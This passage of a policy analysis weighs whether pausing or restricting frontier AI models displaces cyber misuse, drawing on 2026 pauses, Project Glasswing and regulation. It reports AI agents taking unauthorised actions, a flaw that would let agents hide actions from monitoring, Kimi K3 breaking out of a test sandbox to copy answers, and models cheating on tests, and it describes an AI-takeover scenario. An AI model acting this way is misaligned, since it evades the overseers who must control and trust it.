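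People outside OpenAI benefited too. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, and could have let attackers run code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the danger, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

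OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for both training and evaluation. OpenAI had therefore adopted something like the default in the scientists' open letter nearly two weeks before they published it. How well the new defences work is less certain. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

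Neither pause took a released model away from anyone. Criminals already using an OpenAI model in August could keep using it, while any who were waiting for Astra had to wait a little longer. Those waiting might have used something else in the meantime, but they would probably have done so even without the pause.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Unlike the other four interruptions, the export controls in June took models away from people who were already using them. According to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026), the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its most advanced models by foreign nationals. The company cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and one other model. Reports of the suspension's length differ, partly because the restrictions lasted 18 days but customers were without the models for 19.

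Attackers and defenders who had relied on these models both had a reason to look for a substitute, but so far only the defenders have spoken publicly. Researchers and company leaders, including some from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, asked the government to reverse the restrictions, which they said were harming efforts to protect the internet from attacks. Their appeal was public by 16 June, four days into the suspension, so it is better evidence of what security experts feared than of how much harm the suspension did.

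Anthropic was widening access to Mythos when the order came, and had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told the outlet that Mythos didn't necessarily need restricting yet, though a later model might. He saw a large gap between understanding a flaw and carrying out an effective attack. If he is right, the suspension prevented little misuse, so there was little to shift elsewhere, and defenders lost a useful tool.

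This is the year's best case for measuring displacement, because it began and ended on known dates and other developers' models remained in use throughout. If use of uncensored open-weight models had jumped around 12 June and fallen back after 1 July, few explanations other than displacement would fit both changes. Steady growth through June and July would suggest that the suspension made little difference. However, either result would concern a restriction on release, and a limit on testing would not take any model away from customers.

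### What a rival's release can show

Critics of pauses often point to what competitors did in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, contrasts Anthropic's delay with Google's four Gemini 4 models, which came out between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. While Anthropic was delaying one model, it released two others, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

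Google's releases do not show that the delay helped Google. Google began the series before Anthropic mentioned the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, and well before Amodei's essay made it widely known. Google must also have started work on these models months earlier. The timing is even clearer for OpenAI's second pause, which began two days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic must have started building that model before the pause.

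New models are now so frequent that some will come out during almost any pause. Leading Chinese and US companies launched at least 26 models in September, according to counts reported by NDTV, so an 11-day pause would coincide with nine or ten launches by chance. A better test would be whether a rival moved a launch forward, bought more computing power or dropped a safety check after learning of the pause. Internal plans from before and after the announcement could settle this, but companies rarely publish them.

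It was also hard to tell at the time which companies were pausing. In August, the journalist Alex Heath was still discussing whether Anthropic would slow down. He suggested that its alignment work might be ahead of OpenAI's, its internal models might be less capable, or it had seen warning signs it had not discussed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that it had paused riskier training for several weeks after its own incidents. Researchers therefore can't use Anthropic as an unaffected comparison for OpenAI. Rivals' behaviour that August is also poor evidence that one company's pause simply gives the others an advantage, because two of the leading developers were holding back at once.

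Anthropic's delay of its next model can't have shifted any misuse yet, because the model does not exist. If the delay also postpones the model's release, the effects on misuse will begin around when the model would otherwise have come out. Rivals' models will also have changed by then, so it will be very hard to isolate the effect of a six-week delay.

During the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to safety and security work. This suggests that a developer can give its frontier researchers other work during a pause. Critics of restriction worry that researchers will leave for less careful companies, and the transfers don't rule that out.

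### Hugging Face turns to a Chinese model

Hugging Face, the victim of an attack, made the clearest shift from a guarded model to a less-guarded one in 2026. Axios reported that it turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2 after the guardrails of US models got in the way of its work on the July breach.

To find out what an intruder did, an investigator may have to give a model the intruder's commands and malicious code and ask how they work. An attacker who wants to copy or improve the code would ask much the same thing. Without reliable information about who is asking, a filter can't tell the two requests apart and may refuse both. An open-weight model also appeals to victims because they can run it on their own machines and avoid sending private logs or passwords to another company.

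Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model because of the guardrails on models already on the market, which a limit on testing would have left in place. It had also announced the breach by 16 July, a week before Anthropic stopped its tests. The case therefore does not show that restrictions on testing push users towards Chinese models. The switch also moved no misuse, because Hugging Face was a defender. The case's only link to testing is that a test with lowered guardrails led to the attack.

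The case is still some evidence that a skilled user can easily find a substitute, since an attacker with similar skills could have downloaded GLM 5.2. But Hugging Face runs one of the main platforms for sharing open-weight models, so it probably found the switch easier than almost anyone else would. One company's choice in an emergency is also not enough to estimate what share of blocked attackers would do the same.

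Stricter guardrails may block defenders more often. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work and would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. It planned to give a small group of testers fuller access, then expand that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Such a programme would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had joined before the attack or could have been admitted within hours.

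### The data that would reveal displacement

The most convincing evidence would come from tracking the same attacker from one model to another. When a developer closes an account, it could share the linked network addresses, payment details and malicious code with other AI companies, which could search their own records for matches. Unit 42's investigation of the hacker who settled on DeepSeek comes closest to this, but Unit 42 could only infer that OpenAI's controls had played a part in the choice. Regular exchanges of such records could replace guesses like this with counts of attackers who switched models, although they would miss anyone who moved to a model on a private computer.

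Four kinds of data would help, and each could mislead if used alone.

| Data | Who holds it | What would suggest displacement | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used in each attack | AI developers, security companies and victims | Blocked attackers reappear with another model more often than attackers who were not blocked | Investigators get better at identifying models |
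| Use of altered open-weight models | Download sites and companies that run the models for customers | Use jumps when a restriction starts and falls when it ends | A better model comes out, or researchers download more copies |
| Hiring | Employers and, in part, public career profiles | Testers leave a restricted developer for a less careful one at an unusual rate | Higher pay or ordinary turnover |
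| Orders for computing power | Chip makers and cloud companies | A rival places larger orders soon after learning of a restriction | The rival had planned the expansion months earlier |

The first two rows bear directly on misuse. Hiring and computing orders would show only whether a restriction had helped a less careful developer grow. Researchers would still have to find out whether that developer's models led to more harm.

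Short pauses would be hard to study even with good data. If investigators normally traced ten attacks to open-weight models in an 18-day period, the length of the June restrictions, they would trace 16 or more in about one such period in 20 by chance alone. If researchers treated only a count that high as a sign of displacement, the true rate of attacks would have to nearly double to give them an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 100 attacks in a normal period, a rise of about a quarter would give them the same chance. This calculation assumes that attacks happen independently, and a single campaign against hundreds of targets would make the counts vary much more.

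Reports of misuse could also rise during a pause even if the amount of misuse stayed the same. Anthropic's halt and both of OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, which led companies to search their records. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A company that looks harder for accidents will probably notice more misuse too.

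Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. His argument was about safety, but fixed dates would also help researchers measure misuse before a pause and compare it with misuse afterwards. A developer can't announce an emergency halt in advance, but it could publish the exact dates and the work affected soon afterwards. Anthropic gave a start date for its halt of outside cyber tests but no end date.

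## What a delay is worth, and whether other developers can be bound

Even if every attacker whom a careful developer blocks eventually gets an equally capable model elsewhere, supporters of restriction can argue that defenders can use the months in between to fix the flaws attackers would have exploited. They can also argue that governments could hold other developers to the same limits. Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to an Anthropic model, offers some evidence on the value of this delay. The evidence on whether other developers can be bound is more limited and consists mostly of laws, trade rules and diplomatic statements.

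### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access so they could fix their own software first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

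The clearest success was in the Firefox browser. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla writes the browser itself, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to fix it, and most users get its updates automatically.

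Repairs to other open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, many of which depend on volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded how many flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May and how many the projects' maintainers had fixed by then. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the figures to 2 November, and they now cover flaws found by all its Claude models.

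| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reports fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled because maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate of fixing, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. In another 60 to 90 days, they would complete roughly 200 to 290 fixes.

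The 12% looks worse than it is because many of the November reports were recent. But by 20 August, all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed the industry's usual 90-day limit for keeping a flaw private. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only 39% of them by November.

The true number of fixes is probably higher, because some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that do not exist. But Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a repair, and many users may not have installed it. Maintainers seem to deal with the worst flaws first. By May they had fixed 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical, or 14%.

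Defenders now find flaws faster than they can report and repair them. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after being confirmed. Anthropic blames a lack of capacity, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. So a longer delay would help most if somebody also paid for more people to write and check repairs. AI can do part of this work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners now also use Mythos Preview to write repairs.

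Companies that fix their own code may not need the most capable model. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have fixed by November. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't give the severity of those flaws, but it suggests that code ownership greatly affects how many flaws get fixed.

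Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Anthropic has not said how many the partners fixed. This is the most important missing number because their software runs much of the internet. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

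Outsiders can now check a little more. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a fingerprint that lets anyone confirm later that the company hasn't changed the details. In June, VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that the one numbered flaw in Anthropic's original announcement was missing from the list, and that the public count of fixed flaws had stayed at 27 for almost three weeks. That flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, was on the list by November. A hash can prove that Anthropic had a finding on a certain date, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone installed the fix.

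### Why delaying a release differs from delaying a test

Glasswing's partners benefited because they had Mythos Preview before the public did. They got it early because Anthropic had already seen what the model could do. If Anthropic had tested it later, it would also have warned the partners later.

The invented schedules below show the difference. In each one, a developer tests for 30 days before giving anyone else access, an equally capable open-weight model appears on day 150 whatever the developer does, and attackers can get past the public version's guardrails.

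| Schedule | Defenders get the model | Attackers get it or an equal | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone after testing | Day 30 | Day 30 | None |
| Defenders first, public 90 days later | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days |
| Defenders first, public 170 days later | Day 30 | Day 150 | 120 days |
| Testing starts 60 days late, then defenders first | Day 90 | Day 150 | 60 days |

Delaying the public release gives defenders more time, but only until attackers can get an equal model elsewhere. Delaying the tests halves the longest head start defenders could have had. Effective guardrails on the public version would lengthen the head start in the first two schedules, because attackers would get less from that version.

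Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the partners did. The company released Fable, a version with guardrails, to the public in June, about two months after the partners got Mythos. That is less than the 90 days the software industry normally allows for fixing a single flaw. Government restrictions also slowed some defenders. According to Zvi's *AI #167*, the White House vetoed an expansion of access to Mythos that spring. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, but it thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

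On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Parts of that lead disappeared sooner. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 16 weeks after Glasswing began. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated company network in The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and four publicly released closed models had also done it.

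Kimi K3 was much further behind at exploiting flaws in well-built software. In a test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's code engine, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. Defenders of small, poorly protected networks therefore had about four months before an open-weight model could sometimes take over such a network by itself, and browser makers had longer before one could exploit flaws in their software.

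### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to using a new model for research, not to testing it or giving defenders access. The wait is half to three quarters as long as a four-month capability lag, but it would reduce the developer's lead by less than that. Researchers would keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them.

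If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Setback from a 60-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.25 times | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a rough upper limit on the speedup from one new model, because the gain came from a year of new models and other changes. A 90-day wait for a new model would therefore probably set a company back by less than 45 days at present. If each new model made progress 1.25 times as fast, three such waits in a year would set the company back by about 54 days in total.

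The lead might shrink by less than this, because Chinese developers who distil American models would have to wait longer for the next one, and American rivals under the same law would lose time too. But the wait will set companies back further as AI gets better at research. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a company that waited 90 days to use it would lose 81 days, since the model would have let it do those 90 days of work in nine. Companies would then have the strongest reason to evade the rule when recursive self-improvement had become a serious possibility.

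### The case against holding models back

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in the summer of 2026, argues that delaying release may be harmful unless the company also slows development and internal use. The main risk it describes is an AI takeover, whether the AI acts for itself or for a small group of people. In its scenario, a company uses one model internally to build a stronger successor, and the first model's goals shape the successor's. By the time anyone asks whether the successor is safe to release, it may be too late to intervene. Meanwhile, the public has seen only older models and has little idea of what is coming.

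Project Glasswing does not fully answer this objection. According to AI Futures Notes, limited access for outside partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. A few hundred security teams can use the model to repair software, but the rest of society learns little about it. AI Futures Notes argues that Mythos should have been released soon after training, since models at that level probably do not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

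On misuse, though, AI Futures Notes judges that delaying a release is good in the near term, unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term. It also acknowledges that public release helps rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or distil it, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. Someone who wants fewer cyberattacks over the next few months could accept the whole argument and still support a short delay. The argument is tentative, and its author says they could easily change their mind.

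The Economist also argues, in the editorial that Mint republished, that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power and the eventual release would come as a shock. This is a good reason to avoid long or unpredictable delays. But if every model reached the public 90 days late, the public would still get each improvement in turn, and no step would be larger than before. The Economist supports an evaluation period followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions. It wants elected leaders to decide how much risk is acceptable and technical bodies to evaluate the models.

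Some in the Trump administration think even a few weeks' delay is too long. Zvi's *AI #176 Part 2* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, as saying that holding back cutting-edge tools for several weeks "would probably be bad for American innovation". Zvi thought the delay to GPT-5.6 had been annoying but not very important.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, published on 24 November, Brinton proposes that developers use only publicly released models for their own research. He calculates from METR's data that between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. He thinks this gap hides progress from the public and worsens the race between developers. His rule would let companies keep earning money from their models, and he believes it would preserve the US lead over China, although he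 doubts it would slow development enough by itself.

Brinton's rule would bar a company's researchers from using a new model until customers could. That would give the company a reason to finish its guardrails quickly, but also a reason to declare weak guardrails good enough. Releasing the model early with weak guardrails would shorten defenders' head start. Under a strict reading, the rule would have barred Anthropic from using Mythos in its research during Glasswing, because giving a model to 50 partners is not a public release. The rule would not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face if regulators treated capability tests as separate from research.

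### How far European law reaches

The EU AI Act already covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carry "systemic risk". According to AI Futures Notes, the main duties of their developers are to notify the authorities, evaluate the models, reduce their risks and meet certain cybersecurity requirements.

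Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk. Some efficient models may fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its final training run took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this does not happen automatically.

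The Act is much weaker against people who alter a model after downloading it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes over the developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the market. But the Commission can't retrieve copies already downloaded, and a developer with few European customers might leave the market.

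The EU AI Act also does little to bind rivals' testing, because it generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. AI Futures Notes criticises the Act, along with California's and New York's laws, for this sort of gap, because rules that apply at release can widen the difference between internal and public models. The Act could still reduce displacement at release. An attacker whom Claude refused would gain less by switching to a Chinese company's online service if that service had to manage the same risks to sell in Europe.

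### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

A rule covering both the United States and China would bind nearly all the leading developers. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said then that the aim was partly to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

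At their September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese leaders agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. According to InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

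Testing became part of the plans on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes Bessent as saying that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives the same account and adds that he expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. Exchanging methods could make tests in both countries safer and more accurate, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test or to wait.

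The incident channel would need institutions that neither country fully has. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

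The aim Bessent stated in May conflicts with many Chinese companies' practice of releasing models for anyone to download, because a government can't then keep those models from non-state actors. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups. An agreement not to release the weights of the most dangerous models would do more to limit displacement than anything announced so far. It would also restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, which mostly keep their best models closed already.

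### What the Kimi K3 incident says about shared interests

China's developers would have their own reasons to want safer tests if their models behaved as American ones did in the summer's accidents. Some evidence that they do comes from a test in which Kimi K3 copied answers from GitHub. Frontier Security, an American company, made the test public on 5 August, according to RANE (2026). The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that Frontier was testing the model's defensive skills and that a configuration error had left an internet connection open.

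The incident suggests that Chinese developers would have similar accidents if they made the same mistakes in similar tests. It is not evidence about Moonshot's own precautions, because Kimi K3 attacked nobody and Moonshot did not run the test. If an agent under test in Beijing broke into an American hospital, the Chinese government would have to explain why that was not an attack. This risk gives both countries a reason to share methods for isolating agents during tests, even while they compete.

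Developers can share an interest in preventing accidents without sharing one in preventing misuse. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* quotes Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, who thinks the model's shortcut showed that it lacked internal guardrails. The shortcut is weak evidence of that, because every model AISI tested cheated sometimes. The British and American government assessment provides better evidence, since its testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot suffers little harm when a stranger uses its model against a foreign company, but it could take much of the blame for an accident in its own laboratory.

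### What chip controls can and cannot do

Export controls on chips don't need a rival's consent. They limit how much computing power Chinese developers can buy, which should slow the training of new models. If tighter controls lengthened the US lead in capability from four months to six, a 90-day wait would take up half of it instead of three quarters, even before allowing for the work that continues during the wait.

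In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the US lead for a similar reason, to give the United States more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. But the controls could make an agreement harder to reach. Before the dialogue began, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two governments discuss chips in separate meetings, to improve the atmosphere.

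Some chips still reach China despite the current controls, and Zvi estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips there make up about 3% of the world's computing power. Open-weight models also remain close behind the leading closed American models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in September Mozilla put the gap at just over four months. It also reports that OpenAI now supports a push in Congress for tighter limits. OpenAI would profit if Chinese competitors fell behind, so there is reason to look for evidence beyond its own warnings.

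Chip controls also do nothing to a model that already exists. A criminal can run a published model on eight rented chips in almost any country. The controls may therefore delay attackers' access to a given capability, but they don't require the Chinese developer to test its model or add guardrails.

### What outsiders could verify

A rival developer's promise is worth more if others can tell when the developer breaks it. The promises that matter most in this dispute differ greatly in how easily outsiders could check them.

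| Promise | What an outsider could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish weights only with working guardrails | The guardrails, by downloading the model | Whether the developer tested it first |
| Give defenders access before the public | Release dates and defenders' own accounts | How many flaws they fixed privately |
| Isolate dangerous tests | The sandbox, if the developer allows a visit | Tests elsewhere, and escapes that nobody noticed |
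| Wait before using a model in research | Very little without staff and records | When the model was ready and who used it |
| Limit the size of training runs | Large data centres and chip purchases | What the chips are computing |

Embedded evaluators could check whether an American company is observing a waiting period. But the Chinese government is unlikely to let American evaluators into Moonshot, and the US government is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into Anthropic. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other can still make agreements. Until that technology exists, a mutual limit on testing or internal use would depend heavily on trust.

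Released models are easier to check. The British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot began offering the model and four days before the planned deadline for publishing its weights. They did not need inspectors in Beijing, although the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run. An international rule could require every developer to wait, perhaps 60 days, between offering a powerful model through its own servers and publishing the weights, and anyone could see whether a company had complied. But the testers would also need the power to extend the wait after a bad result. They had no such power over Kimi K3, and by 7 August anyone could download it.
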